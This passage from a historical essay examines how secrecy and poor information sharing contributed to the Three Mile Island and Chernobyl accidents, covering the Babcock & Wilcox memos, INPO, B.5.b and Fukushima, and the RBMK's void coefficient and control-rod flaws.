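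Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher, objected that a list of secrecy's costs does not tell us how much secrecy is best. He accepted that the costs are real but saw no sign that they grow with time, since the NSA and defence companies did not seem much worse in the 1980s than in the 1950s. Bradshaw thought the best counterexample would be a major success by an institution that had been secret for decades. GCHQ's work in 1970 and 1973 seems to fit, at least as a success in discovery. Some evidence also suggests that the NSA kept its skill for longer. Landau (2015), in *Under the Radar*, defends Google's decision to ask the NSA for help after intruders broke into its systems, on the grounds that no other government agency had the necessary expertise. *Secret Innovation*, which uses a mathematical model of research organisations, finds that secrecy has an advantage because it lets junior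 researchers test a politically risky idea that a manager in an open institution would refuse to approve.

Lewis suggested releasing information in whatever way helps good actors more than bad ones. Often that means publishing it, and sometimes it means telling only selected people. IBM and the NSA did something like this with differential cryptanalysis. They used it to strengthen a cipher that anyone could use, but kept the attack secret. Whether that was good depends on who counts as a good actor. American banks were safer as a result, but the people who relied on FEAL had done nothing wrong and were left with a weak cipher.

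## Three Mile Island and the warnings that were not passed on, 1977 to 2012

Civil nuclear power in the United States was much more open than the weapons programmes or the cipher agencies. By the 1970s private companies ran most of the power reactors, and anyone could read the licensing files in a public reading room in Washington. Several engineers foresaw the accident at Three Mile Island. None of what they wrote was classified, but none of them managed to get a warning to the people running the plant.

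### A misleading water level

Three Mile Island and Davis-Besse, a plant in Ohio, both had pressurised water reactors made by Babcock & Wilcox. In these reactors, the cooling water is at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, so it stays liquid at over 300 °C. It boils a separate supply of water, the feedwater, in steam generators. The cooling water fills its whole circuit except the top of the pressuriser, a tall tank where a cushion of steam absorbs changes in pressure. If the pressure gets too high, a relief valve on the tank opens. If that valve sticks open, operators can close a second one, the block valve.

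The operators had no gauge for the water level in the core, so they relied on the level in the pressuriser. This works when a pipe leaks, because the level and the pressure fall together. But if the leak is at the top of the pressuriser, the pressure drops until water elsewhere in the reactor boils. Steam takes up far more room than the water it came from, so it pushes water up into the pressuriser. The gauge can then read full while the reactor is running out of water.

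*Three Mile Island* (1980), Rogovin and Frampton's report of an inquiry for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reconstructs the evening of 24 September 1977 at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant almost minute by minute. At 9.34 p.m., with the reactor at 9 per cent of full power, a false signal cut off the feedwater to one of the two steam generators. About a minute later the control system cut off the main feedwater to the other, and one of the two emergency feedwater pumps failed to reach full speed. The relief valve opened, as it should have, but a relay was missing from its control circuit, so it opened and shut rapidly and then stuck open. An operator shut down the reactor.

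After about three minutes the pressure had fallen far enough for emergency pumps to start injecting water automatically. Three minutes later the crew saw the pressuriser level rising and turned the pumps off. One plant procedure required them to control the level in this way, while another required them to keep the pressure high enough to prevent boiling. The water soon began to boil, and the level went off the top of the scale. Alarms came too fast for anyone to analyse, and an indicator wrongly showed the relief valve as closed.

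After about 22 minutes, one operator noticed that pressure was rising in the containment, the sealed building around the reactor, and realised that water was escaping. He closed the block valve. The steam bubbles collapsed, the pressuriser level dropped, and the crew restarted the injection pumps. The plant was stable about an hour after the trouble began.

### The same fault at full power

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island was running at 97 per cent of full power when its feedwater stopped. The emergency feedwater pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed, so the steam generators got no water for eight minutes. The relief valve opened and then failed to close. A light in the control room suggested it had closed, but showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it.

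President Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, a mathematician, to investigate. According to its *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1979), the emergency pumps came on automatically, but the operators cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. They were afraid of "going solid", which means filling the pressuriser completely and losing its steam cushion. More than 100 alarms sounded in the early stages.

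For over an hour and a half, the main coolant pumps kept a mixture of water and steam moving through the core, which was enough to cool it. Then the operators turned off the last of these pumps because the steam was making them vibrate. The steam and water separated, and the upper part of the core dried out. The fuel's zirconium casing reacted with steam, which produced hydrogen and more heat. Someone closed the block valve 2 hours and 22 minutes into the accident, but for much of the day the crew still injected too little water.

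In 1979 the Kemeny Commission reported estimates of melted fuel that ranged from none to a few tons. When engineers got inside the reactor in the mid-1980s, they found that about half the core had melted and that about 20 tonnes had run down to the bottom of the reactor vessel. Even so, the containment held almost all the radioactive iodine. Between 13 and 17 curies escaped, compared with about 20,000 in the Windscale fire.

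The Davis-Besse crew in Ohio had made the same mistake, but their reactor gave off much less heat. It was new and had produced only as much energy as it would in one day at full power, so its fuel gave off less than a tenth as much decay heat as the fuel at Three Mile Island. The crew also closed the block valve two hours sooner. Rogovin and Frampton thought that without this luck, the damage would very likely have been as severe as at Three Mile Island.

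### The memos at Babcock & Wilcox

Joseph Kelly, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, spent two days at Davis-Besse after the 1977 event. In October the operators there interfered with emergency injection a second time. On 1 November Kelly wrote to seven managers to suggest new instructions on when operators could safely stop the pumps. He got one reply, from Frank Walters in customer services, who thought the crew had acted correctly given their training. Walters was worried about "going solid", which means filling the reactor coolant system completely with water. He later admitted that he had misunderstood which part of the event Kelly meant.

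Kelly then asked Bert Dunn, who ran the group that analysed emergency cooling, to write a stronger memo. On 9 February 1978, Dunn wrote that if the reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have been uncovered and the fuel damaged. A week later he and customer services agreed that operators could stop the pumps only if a second injection system had taken over or the water was at least 50 °F (28 °C) below its boiling point at the current pressure.

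Dunn and Kelly believed that the company had sent this rule to every plant, but it had not. Walters still feared that water would surge through the safety valves and asked a colleague to discuss it with Dunn, but they never met. In August Walters's manager sent the question to Bruce Karrasch, Kelly's manager. Karrasch noticed two narrow questions about water surges, missed the request to settle the whole policy and did not raise the matter with Kelly. Early in 1979 he told customer services informally that he saw no problem. Walters's manager could not tell whether he meant that the rule was safe to send or that the plants did not need it, and was still trying to reach Karrasch when the accident happened.

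Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before Three Mile Island, and the company had not told its customers. Draft chapters of the Rogovin inquiry, which a senior NRC official sent to a member of the public (Denton, 1980), show that the company could write to customers quickly when it chose to. After a fault at a Californian plant in March 1978, it told its site managers everywhere except Three Mile Island that the pressuriser level and the pressure together showed whether the reactor was full of water. This was true only while the pressure was high enough to prevent boiling.

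### Warnings from outside the company

Carl Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned power company, reached the same conclusion by calculation. He suspected that a full pressuriser might lead an operator to stop the injection pumps too early. His employer sent the study to Babcock & Wilcox in April 1978. Babcock & Wilcox replied in January 1979, agreeing that the level alone was unreliable. The reply's author did not press the point because he too thought that Dunn's rule had been sent out. Babcock & Wilcox did not tell its other customers about Michelson's concern.

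Michelson's friend Jesse Ebersole sat on a committee of experts that advised the NRC. In November 1977 he sent the NRC's staff 26 questions about a proposed plant at Pebble Springs, Oregon. One asked how the operator would interpret the level in the pressuriser. Babcock & Wilcox wrote about 50 pages of answers in less than ten days and missed that question. The utility and the NRC's staff did not notice the omission. Ebersole did, and he raised the question again at a committee meeting in January 1978, but then let it drop because he felt he had made everyone aware of it. The licensing files were open to the public, so Ebersole had in effect published the right question 16 months before the accident, but nobody acted on it.

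The NRC had also looked into the Davis-Besse event. In October 1977 its reactor specialists wrote a note asking why the crew had stopped the injection pumps, but the inspectors at the plant never received it. According to the Kemeny Commission, the NRC's published description of the event left out the operators' decision to stop the pumps and listed the event as a valve malfunction. James Creswell, an NRC inspector, raised the operators' action again in 1978 and got no response for about five months. He went to two of the commissioners a week before the Three Mile Island accident.

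European engineers had come across the problem earlier. In 1971 a Belgian safety official asked the American authorities about a leak at the top of the pressuriser in reactors made by Westinghouse, another American company. Westinghouse's analysts had calculated that the water level would rise, but the simulator the company used to train operators showed it falling. In August 1974 a relief valve stuck open at Beznau in Switzerland, and the pressuriser filled. The operators closed the line within about three minutes. Westinghouse did not send its report on the event to the American regulator, because the plant had behaved as expected.

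Of these warnings, the Beznau report came closest to being an official secret. After Three Mile Island, the Swiss government gave the NRC a copy on condition that it stay confidential. The NRC at first intended to publish only a short, Swiss-approved statement that did not mention the water level. Members of the Rogovin inquiry objected, and the restriction was lifted. They also recognised that foreign governments might stop sharing such reports if they could not rely on the United States to keep them confidential.

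### Why nobody passed them on

The Kemeny Commission found that plant owners and manufacturers had a strong financial disincentive to report safety problems, because a report might lead to stricter rules and nobody knew who would have to pay for the changes. After the accident, the owner of Three Mile Island sued Babcock & Wilcox, and they settled in 1983. The owner also claimed $4 billion from the NRC for not telling it about Davis-Besse. The NRC rejected that claim, according to *TMI Lessons*, a blog post by Devanney, an advocate of nuclear power.

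In *TMI Operators Took Actions They Were Trained to Take*, Mike Derivan, the shift supervisor at Davis-Besse in 1977, says he believes that both inquiries avoided blaming Babcock & Wilcox's training because a lawsuit was coming. He admits that this is speculation, and the Kemeny Commission did criticise the operators' training and the company's failure to pass on warnings. But he is right that calling the accident "operator error" was unfair to the operators. The NRC's investigators concluded that the accident would not have happened if the crew had followed their procedures for a loss of water, but the crew did not know they were losing water, and the Kemeny Commission found those procedures inconsistent and misleading.

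Rogovin and Frampton found no evidence that anyone at Babcock & Wilcox had deliberately suppressed Kelly's and Dunn's concerns. This is plausible, since Dunn put a blunt warning in writing and it circulated for a year. Commercial pressure seems to have affected which concerns the company dealt with first. Babcock & Wilcox had received about 10,000 letters from the Tennessee Valley Authority since 1970, about 2,000 of them on safety, and it gave priority to letters tied to a licensing or construction deadline and those on which the customer insisted. Michelson's letter had no deadline. This seems to fit the asymmetry claim's prediction that safety work loses out to product work, but secrecy was not the cause here.

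Many of those involved said more urgent work had kept them from dealing with the warnings, and Rogovin and Frampton could not decide whether this was a reason or an excuse. Investigators also concentrated on the broken part. The relief valve at Davis-Besse came from a different manufacturer than those at similar plants, so an NRC inspector concluded that the event held no general lesson. He ignored the fact that any relief valve can stick.

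Even a good report might not have reached the control room. At Three Mile Island, analysts without a nuclear background screened reports from other plants. Their summaries could take months to reach the training department, which held one two-hour class a year on other plants' experience. The plant's crew had also seen a relief valve open by mistake in March 1978, and the plant added the misleading light in response.

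Rogovin and Frampton doubted that one more piece of information would have helped, since the crew had already disregarded much of what their instruments showed. But Dunn had proposed a rule, and operators in those years followed rules closely. Derivan recalls that trainees who let the pressuriser fill could fail Babcock & Wilcox's examination. All five licensed operators involved at Davis-Besse went along with stopping the pumps, and the crew at Three Mile Island did much the same 18 months later. Operators this obedient would probably have followed a better rule too, and the Kemeny Commission found that the core would have survived if the Three Mile Island crew had left the pumps running. Publishing Dunn's memo might have achieved much less than sending the rule to the plants.

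### INPO and WANO

The Kemeny Commission wanted someone to collect and analyse operating experience from every nuclear plant and send the lessons quickly to the others. The power companies had begun planning their own organisation that spring, and in December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), with a veteran of the naval reactor programme as its first president.

INPO sends teams, which include engineers from other plants, to inspect and grade each plant. According to the GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, INPO's standards are broader than the NRC's rules. INPO also reviews fault reports, picks out the important ones and tells every member what to do about them. Babcock & Wilcox had failed to do this with the nine stuck valves.

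INPO's inspections are confidential. The usual justification is that staff speak more freely, and inspectors write more harshly, when newspapers and plaintiffs' lawyers won't see the results. Other chief executives do hear the grades, and INPO relies on embarrassment and insurance premiums to make bad plants improve. A campaign group sued for INPO documents held by the NRC, but in 1992 a federal appeals court let the NRC withhold them because INPO had supplied them voluntarily.

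Confidentiality did harm at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, where INPO criticised the management privately for years without much effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators were sleeping on duty.

Alongside this private system, plants must report certain events to the NRC, which publishes the reports. Before the accident the NRC had received such reports but had no systematic way of reviewing them. In July 1979 it approved a new office to analyse them. Rogovin and Frampton warned that the office would become an "ivory tower" because it could only make recommendations, which other officials could ignore. They wanted its recommendations to be binding unless the commissioners or a senior official overruled them.

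After Chernobyl, operators in other countries copied INPO by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989. Like INPO, WANO reviews plants in confidence. According to WANO's *Our History*, its more than 120 members run over 430 reactors.

### Fewer shutdowns

A typical American plant had six automatic scrams a year in the early 1980s, according to the NRC's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report*. Public Utilities Fortnightly's *Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (1996) gives the industry's own figure, that unplanned automatic shutdowns fell by almost 90 per cent between 1980 and 1995. Plants also produced more electricity. They ran at about 63 per cent of capacity in the early 1980s, and by 1995 the median plant was capable of about 83 per cent, though the two measures differ slightly.

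Precursors, the smaller events that show how a later accident could happen, also became less serious. For each important event, NRC analysts estimate the chance that it would have led to core damage. From 1997 to 2012 they found only one event with a chance of at least one in a thousand, compared with many in the 1970s.

Sharing information probably contributed to this, but it is hard to say how much. Every American nuclear utility joined INPO, so there are no American plants outside it to compare. The NRC also ordered many changes to equipment and training after 1979, and owners had a strong reason to prevent unplanned shutdowns, since a reactor earns nothing while it is off.

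The count of scrams can also mislead. In 1989 INPO's president complained to the NRC that official attention to the numbers could encourage unsafe practices. An operator who ought to shut down a reactor might hesitate, to protect the plant's record. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999), by the campaign group POGO, concluded that the NRC had let significant safety problems remain unsolved for years while these figures improved. Japan had one of the lowest rates of unplanned shutdowns in the world before the Fukushima accident. Scrams are frequent and expensive, so companies notice them quickly, but a low count is little evidence of how ready a plant is for a rare disaster.

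### The reactor lid at Davis-Besse

The only very serious precursor after 1996 was at Davis-Besse. The cooling water in these reactors contains boric acid, which absorbs neutrons. If the water leaks, it leaves behind acid that can eat through ordinary steel. In March 2002, workers repairing cracked nozzles, the tubes that carry the control rods through the reactor's lid, found a hole in the lid about the size of a pineapple. The acid had eaten through about 17 centimetres of steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a centimetre thick to hold back the pressure. If the lining had burst, water would have poured out at the top of the reactor, and the break might have damaged nearby control rods.

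The danger was public knowledge. The NRC had warned every plant about boric acid corrosion in 1988, and French engineers had found a leaking nozzle in 1991. After an American plant found dangerous cracks, the NRC asked other plants in August 2001 to look for them. It prepared an order to close Davis-Besse for inspection by the end of that year. The owner, FirstEnergy, asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February 2002. The NRC's inspector general later found that concern about the company's costs had influenced this decision.

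FirstEnergy had photographs from 2000 that showed rust-coloured acid running down the lid. Its staff gave the NRC misleading accounts of earlier inspections, which helped to keep the plant running, and in 2006 the company's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution. Unlike in 1977, a company had withheld safety information. But the NRC already knew enough to want the reactor shut, and neither its inspectors nor INPO's visiting teams had found the corrosion. General warnings and confidential reviews were of little use once managers had decided to put off inspecting the lid.

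### B.5.b

The American requirement known as B.5.b is a better example of harm from restricted sharing. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC worried that terrorists might crash an airliner into a nuclear plant. Section B.5.b of a security order it sent to the plants in February 2002 required them to prepare ways of cooling the reactor and its used fuel after a fire or explosion had destroyed a large part of the site. Plants bought portable pumps and worked out how to operate valves and cooling systems by hand without electricity. The NRC gave the details only to people with a need to know, because the details would have shown an attacker what a plant could not survive.

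The NRC also told Japan's nuclear safety agency about the measures in 2006 and 2008, but the agency did not pass them on to the companies that ran the reactors. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut off almost all power at Fukushima Daiichi, and three reactors melted down over the next few days. An inquiry set up by the Japanese parliament concluded in July 2012 that the accident might have been preventable if the agency had told the plant's owner about B.5.b and the owner had adopted the measures.

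The case against secrecy is slightly weaker than this suggests. In March 2009 the NRC published the general requirement in its regulations, without the details, so Japanese companies could have read that American plants had to plan for such a loss. The American plans also assumed an attack on part of the site. The NRC did not require the portable equipment to survive an earthquake or a flood, and the tsunami could have swept away pumps stored on low ground at Fukushima. The training might have been more valuable than the pumps, because the Fukushima crews had to work out in the dark how to open vents by hand and connect fire engines to the reactors.

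## The flaws of the Chernobyl reactor and who was told of them, 1975 to 1986

Soviet reactor engineers, like the engineers who foresaw Three Mile Island, found the faults behind a disaster years before it happened. The Three Mile Island engineers were free to share nearly everything they knew, while the Soviet engineers worked under secrecy rules that came from the weapons programme. They still told the power stations about some of the faults. Plant staff never learned the real cause of an accident in 1975, but in 1984 the reactor's designers wrote to the plants about the fault that probably set off the Chernobyl explosion.

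The fullest account is the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), by a group of safety experts who advised the agency. It reprints two Soviet reports from 1991. A commission under Nikolai Shteynberg wrote the first for the Soviet nuclear regulator and strongly criticized the designers. The second came from a working group that included the directors of NIKIET, which designed the reactor, and the Kurchatov Institute, which managed the science behind it. The institutes had good reason to defend the design, but their group also blamed both of the flaws described below.

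### Steam that raised the power

In the RBMK, graphite slowed the neutrons, and the cooling water's main effect on the chain reaction was to absorb some of them. Steam absorbs far fewer, so when the water boiled, more neutrons were left to split uranium, and the rising power boiled more water. In reactors where the cooling water also slows the neutrons, boiling lowers the power, because steam slows fewer of them. Engineers call steam bubbles voids, and the void coefficient is the change in reactivity for a given change in the proportion of steam. The RBMK's was usually positive, so more steam raised the power.

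Engineers often measure reactivity in units of β, the fraction of neutrons that appear late, which is roughly half a per cent. If reactivity rises above β, the chain reaction no longer depends on the late neutrons, and power can double many times in a second, too fast for any control rod to keep up.

The void coefficient changed as the reactor ran. A new RBMK core had more reactivity than it needed, so operators started with about 200 extra absorbers in place of some of the fuel. These often absorbed neutrons that the steam had not. As the fuel burned up, operators removed the absorbers to keep the reactor going, and the void coefficient rose. Pulling out control rods raised it in the same way. The table gives measurements from three reactors, expressed as the reactivity gained or lost if steam replaced all the water in the core.

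| Reactor | With a new core | With well-used fuel |
|---|---|---|
| Leningrad 1 | −0.22β, with 211 extra absorbers | +5.1β, with 32 |
| Chernobyl 1 | −0.16β, with 215 extra absorbers | +4.9β, with 39 |
| Chernobyl 2 | −0.38β, with 179 extra absorbers | +5.3β, with 40 |

The designers had calculated very different figures. They expected reactivity to rise by about 2β as the water thinned out and then fall below zero, so that a reactor that lost all its water would shut itself down. The true figure of about 5β meant that its power would run away. Shteynberg's commission attributed the error to poor computers and programs, and the high void coefficient itself to a wish to get as much energy as possible from each load of fuel.

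In normal operation, the reactor was still stable against a rise in power, because hotter fuel absorbs more neutrons and this outweighed the effect of the steam. But Soviet engineers had measured this only above half power. Nobody had calculated what would happen at low power, and no rule stopped operators from running the reactor there. Soviet regulations from 1974 required designers to prove that any reactor that could become unstable in this way was safe. The commission found no such proof for Chernobyl's fourth unit.

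### Rods that began by adding power

Each control rod moved up and down in its own channel, filled with cooling water. The upper part of the rod absorbed neutrons, and below it hung a length of graphite called a displacer. When operators pulled the absorber out of the core, the displacer rose into its place and kept the water out. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so with the displacer, moving a rod in or out had a greater effect on the chain reaction.

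The core was 7 metres high, and the World Nuclear Association gives the length of the displacer as 4.5 metres. With the rod fully out, the displacer hung in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water above it and the same below. When the rod started down, the absorber lowered the reactivity at the top of the core, while the displacer pushed water out of the bottom and raised the reactivity there. In some conditions the second effect was larger, so an emergency shutdown would begin by increasing the power. This is known as the positive scram effect.

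The rods were also slow, taking 18 seconds to go all the way in, because they fitted their channels so closely that they had to force their way through the water. At that speed, about 0.4 metres a second, the displacer took about three seconds to push out the water below it.

The size of the core made things worse. It was nearly 12 metres wide, and distant parts affected one another so little that they behaved almost like separate reactors. In some states a layer between 0.7 and 2 metres high could sustain a chain reaction by itself, so the reaction could run away at the bottom of the core while the rods were shutting down the top.

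The 1965 draft design had absorbers that covered the whole height of the core, and 68 emergency rods. In the final version the absorbers were shortened to 5 metres, and the first reactors had 21 emergency rods. The designers wrote that an RBMK station supplied so much of its region's electricity that the usual rapid shutdown was unacceptable, so in nearly all emergencies the system would lower the power in a controlled way instead. Their decision to put electricity supply ahead of rapid shutdown did not depend on secrecy.

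Both flaws got worse as operators pulled rods out. Operators tracked this with the reactivity margin, the amount of control-rod absorption still in the core, counted in standard rods. The rules called for 26 to 30 at full power. Below 26 the chief engineer had to give permission to continue, and at 15 the operators had to shut the reactor down. In calculations made after the accident, a scram with a margin of about 30 cut reactivity strongly from the start. With 15, it removed less than β in the first six seconds, and with 7 it added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

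The staff did not know this and thought the margin was there to give them enough rods to keep the power evenly spread across the core. The reactor had no alarm for a low margin and did not shut down automatically when the margin fell too far. The computer that calculated it was about 50 metres from the control desk and took minutes to produce a figure.

### Leningrad, 1975

On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel broke up in the first RBMK, Unit 1 of the Leningrad plant, and released radioactivity. The official explanation was a manufacturing defect in the channel. The ministry responsible for the reactor's design privately disagreed, and in May 1976 it set up a commission on RBMK safety. The commission's founding resolution covered the reactivity that steam would add if cooling water were lost, and the need for an emergency system fast enough to overcome it.

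The Kurchatov Institute wanted an additional, faster shutdown system. The ministry's commission recommended that the two institutes check whether the existing one was adequate, but Shteynberg's commission found that nobody had followed the recommendations. After Chernobyl, engineers developed a system that inserts 24 rods into the core in less than 2.5 seconds, and tested it at full scale in 1987 and 1988. They could probably have built something similar in the ten years before the accident.

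After 1975, the designers switched to slightly richer fuel and added automatic controls for separate regions of the core. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the limits of 26 and 15 rods also date from this time. Plant staff therefore received limits that came out of the accident, but not the main reason for those limits.

Shteynberg's commission concluded that nobody had told the people in charge of RBMK plants the real cause of the accident. The IAEA's advisers described the same failure more mildly, as a lack of communication between organisations. Both descriptions may be accurate. One ministry designed the reactor and another, the Ministry of Power, ran Chernobyl, so news of faults had to pass between them. But poor communication does not explain why the official cause was a manufacturing defect when the design ministry's own experts were discussing the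 reactor's design. This is the clearest case in the Chernobyl record of officials withholding safety information from people who needed it.

The working group from the institutes mentioned two accidents that destroyed a fuel channel, apparently including the one at Leningrad. It attributed them to uneven power and an interruption in cooling, and did not mention a manufacturing defect. *The Leningrad nuclear power plant Accident (1975)*, by the Ukrainian historians Yusov, Sheretyuk and Karpukhina (2024), counts the Leningrad accident among the preconditions of Chernobyl.

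A similar failure happened at Chernobyl on 9 September 1982. Unit 1 was starting up after maintenance and had reached 20 per cent of full power when one of its fuel channels ruptured and wetted part of the graphite. In a secret message the next day, the KGB (1982) reported that the cause was under investigation, contamination in the plant's rooms had not increased and repairs would take about five days. The IAEA's advisers later judged that the Leningrad and Chernobyl failures had already revealed major weaknesses in the RBMK but had led to very limited changes at most.

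### Ignalina and the letter of February 1984

Physicists found the positive scram effect while testing new reactors before they went into service. In these tests, they moved the control rods one at a time and recorded how much each changed the reactivity. At Ignalina in Lithuania in late 1983, reactivity rose as rods began to move down from their highest position. The physicists measured a slightly weaker effect at Chernobyl's Unit 4, the reactor that exploded in 1986.

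The designers may have known earlier. In February 1977 NIKIET proposed that a scram should also push the short rods up into the bottom of the core, which would offset the effect. Most RBMKs, including Unit 4, never got this change.

The Kurchatov Institute took the measurements seriously and wrote in a letter of 23 December 1983 that a scram might add reactivity after a drop to half power, and that a more thorough analysis would probably find other dangerous situations. It wanted new rods, a careful study of accidents and, in the meantime, a limit on how many rods operators could withdraw completely. The letter was marked "for official use", a restriction below secret.

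NIKIET responded to the problem in a letter of 2 February 1984, signed by its deputy head, Y. M. Cherkashov. The website Forgotten Chernobyl published an English version by a volunteer translator, who warns that readers need some nuclear knowledge to understand it properly. The site's introduction attributes the letter to operators at Ignalina, but the signature and the sender's code are NIKIET's. The date and main proposal match the NIKIET letter that Shteynberg's commission cites, so the translation is probably reliable on the essential points.

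Cherkashov described the effect accurately, explaining the columns of water above and below the displacer. He wrote that reactivity would rise only if rods started from their highest position while the power was concentrated in the lower part of the core. A single manual rod added at most 0.01β, and 24 emergency rods together added 0.03β, about 3 per cent of the reactivity needed for a runaway. Physicists saw no increase when they dropped all the rods at once, because in ordinary running a few dozen rods were already partly in the core and their absorbers outweighed the effect. Cherkashov concluded that the effect was "a known phenomenon" on which decisions had already been made.

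This reassurance depended on the few dozen partly inserted rods. If operators pulled nearly all of them out, nothing would mask the effect, but Cherkashov did not say so. The measurements also came from reactors with fresh fuel, in which steam did not yet add much reactivity. He described the reactor as if it had only one of the two flaws.

He did propose remedies. One was a longer link between absorber and displacer, which would remove the water from the bottom of the core. Another was a rod without a displacer, an idea the designers had dropped from the original design because they had not tested it enough. For the time being, he recommended that operators withdraw no more than 150 of the 211 rods completely and keep the others at least half a metre inside the core. As Shteynberg's commission pointed out, this would have permitted a margin of only 3 to 5 rods, far below the existing minimum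 of 15. An operator who followed his advice could therefore still have blown up the reactor.

The letter went to the heads of the Kursk, Smolensk and Ignalina plants and to Viktor Brukhanov, the head of the Chernobyl plant. So the rod effect was not a state secret, and people other than the designers knew of it. But NIKIET never imposed the limit it had announced, the plants did not put it in their procedures, and nobody explained the danger to the operators. The IAEA's advisers thought the matter had apparently been forgotten because many people believed the dangerous conditions would never occur.

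Another chance came that December, when a council on nuclear power approved plans to bring existing RBMKs partly into line with the safety rules. According to Shteynberg's commission, the council's experts ignored some of the reactors' characteristics that later mattered in the accident. The regulator was in a poor position to insist, because until 1984 it had been a division of the ministry responsible for the design.

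It is unclear how much the specialists at Chernobyl understood. *Prelude*, a blog post, quotes Nikolai Karpan of the plant's nuclear safety office as saying "We knew it was bad. But not that bad!" Although the quote is weak evidence, it fits a letter that described the fault but played down the danger.

### What the KGB reported

The KGB, the Soviet secret police, belonged to neither ministry and could ask specialists what worried them. Historians have published several of its reports on Chernobyl, and people sometimes cite these reports as proof that the authorities knew the reactor was dangerous.

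In February 1979 the KGB (1979) told the Central Committee of the Communist Party that builders had set pillars in the generator hall of Unit 2 up to 100 millimetres out of line, that a manager had ordered workers to fill in the foundations over damaged waterproofing, and that 170 people had been injured in nine months.

Later reports dealt with the reactors. In *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations*, Samoilov (1983) called Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl the most dangerous plants in the country. Their older units had no emergency system for flooding the core, and adding a protective shell to an RBMK was practically impossible. In August 1984, six months after Cherkashov's letter, Turko warned the KGB's office in Pripyat, the town next to Chernobyl, about burst pipes, a lack of backup power for the pumps and cracks where zirconium tubes joined steel ones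 (*Report from Colonel M.A. Turko*, 1984). These joints had already ruptured at Chernobyl, and Turko complained that the station had kept running. Leningrad had prevented such ruptures by fitting an extra sleeve over each joint.

These were real hazards, but neither Samoilov nor Turko mentioned the void coefficient or the control rods. The reports show that officials had secret warnings about the RBMK, but they don't show that officials were warned of the accident that happened. The KGB's specialists were thinking about a pipe breaking and the fuel losing its water, the same accident the designers had prepared for. The KGB was independent of the designers, but that was of little use without someone who knew where to look.

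### The night of 26 April 1986

The accident happened during a safety test that the plant should have completed before Unit 4 went into service in December 1983. The staff wanted to know whether a turbine could power the cooling pumps while it slowed down after the plant lost its electricity supply. Earlier attempts had shown that the generator's controls needed improvement.

The operators began lowering the power early on 25 April, but the regional electricity controller asked them to wait, and the reactor ran at half power for about eleven hours. Xenon-135, which forms in used fuel, absorbs neutrons very strongly and builds up for some hours after power falls. At 00.28 on 26 April, while the operators were switching between control systems, the power dropped from about 500 megawatts to 30, or 1 per cent of the maximum. More xenon accumulated, and to make up for it the operators pulled out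 control rods until the power reached 200 megawatts. The plan had called for at least 700, but they went ahead with the test.

By then the reactor was in nearly the worst possible state for both flaws. Later calculations put the margin at about eight rods or slightly fewer. Most of the rods were at the top, with water below their displacers. Xenon had suppressed power in the middle of the core, leaving peaks near the top and bottom. The void coefficient was high because the fuel was well used and only one extra absorber remained. Water was entering the core only about 3 °C below boiling, so a slight rise in power would produce a lot of steam.

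The test began at 01.23.04. Over the next 35 seconds, four of the eight pumps slowed down and the flow of water fell by 10 to 15 per cent, but the instruments showed no increase in power. At 01.23.40 an operator pressed the emergency shutdown button, for reasons Shteynberg's commission could not establish. Three seconds later, alarms indicated that the power was too high and rising too fast. After another six seconds, an alarm indicated that at least one fuel channel had burst. The control rods jammed about halfway down.

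The most likely explanation combines the two flaws. The rods' displacers pushed water out of the bottom of the core, and power there rose sharply. Some of the fuel broke apart and burst its channels. The space around the core could cope with steam from only two broken channels, so the pressure lifted the 2,000-tonne cover and tore open the rest. Steam then replaced water throughout the core, which added far more reactivity than the rods had. The plant's account, *Reasons and scale of the accident*, also attributes the start of the surge to the rods and its disastrous growth to the steam.

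A 1990 NIKIET study found that the rods would have shifted the power towards the bottom of the core but not enough to damage the fuel, and argued that something else, such as failing pumps, must have contributed. The institutes' working group ran three computer models, which gave peak powers from 3.5 to about 80 times the starting level. None reproduced the alarms at three seconds. Shteynberg's commission replied that slightly different starting conditions would be enough to explain the damage, and that NIKIET had not shown that any other trigger existed. The IAEA's advisers left the question open but thought that the rods had probably been decisive.

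### Would the operators have acted differently?

Operator error was also a cause. The IAEA's advisers criticised the staff for improvising changes to the test while the reactor was in a state nobody had planned for. The staff also clearly broke the rules by letting the margin fall below 15 rods, although they probably did not know its value during the test. The readings they did have were doubtful. On the morning of 25 April the computer gave 13.2 rods, but Nuclear Engineering International notes that this left out twelve partly inserted automatic rods, so the real figure was above 15.

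Still, an operator who believes that a low margin makes the power harder to balance will treat it very differently from one who knows that, when the margin is low, pressing the shutdown button can set off an explosion. The staff had good reason to think that the button would shut the reactor down safely if the test went wrong. Shteynberg's commission thought that they might not have taken the risk if the designers had told them what the margin was for. This seems right, and telling them would have taken almost no effort.

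However, the commission described how an RBMK could reach a similar state without any mistake by the staff. If a fault made the automatic system cut the power from full to 200 or 300 megawatts while the margin was at a permitted 26 rods, xenon could reduce the margin to below 15 rods in about an hour. The rules would then require the operators to shut the reactor down, which could destroy it.

The case for blaming secrecy is therefore strong for Leningrad and weaker for the rods. Officials kept the cause of the 1975 accident from people who could have used the information. But in 1984 the designers, the scientists who oversaw them and the plant managers all had a description of the rod effect, and none of them fixed it. Wider disclosure might have reached people who would have taken it more seriously. After Soviet delegates described the rods at a meeting in Vienna in August 1986, foreign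 analysts were apparently the first to raise the effect publicly. But they already knew the reactor had exploded, which made them much more likely to look for it.

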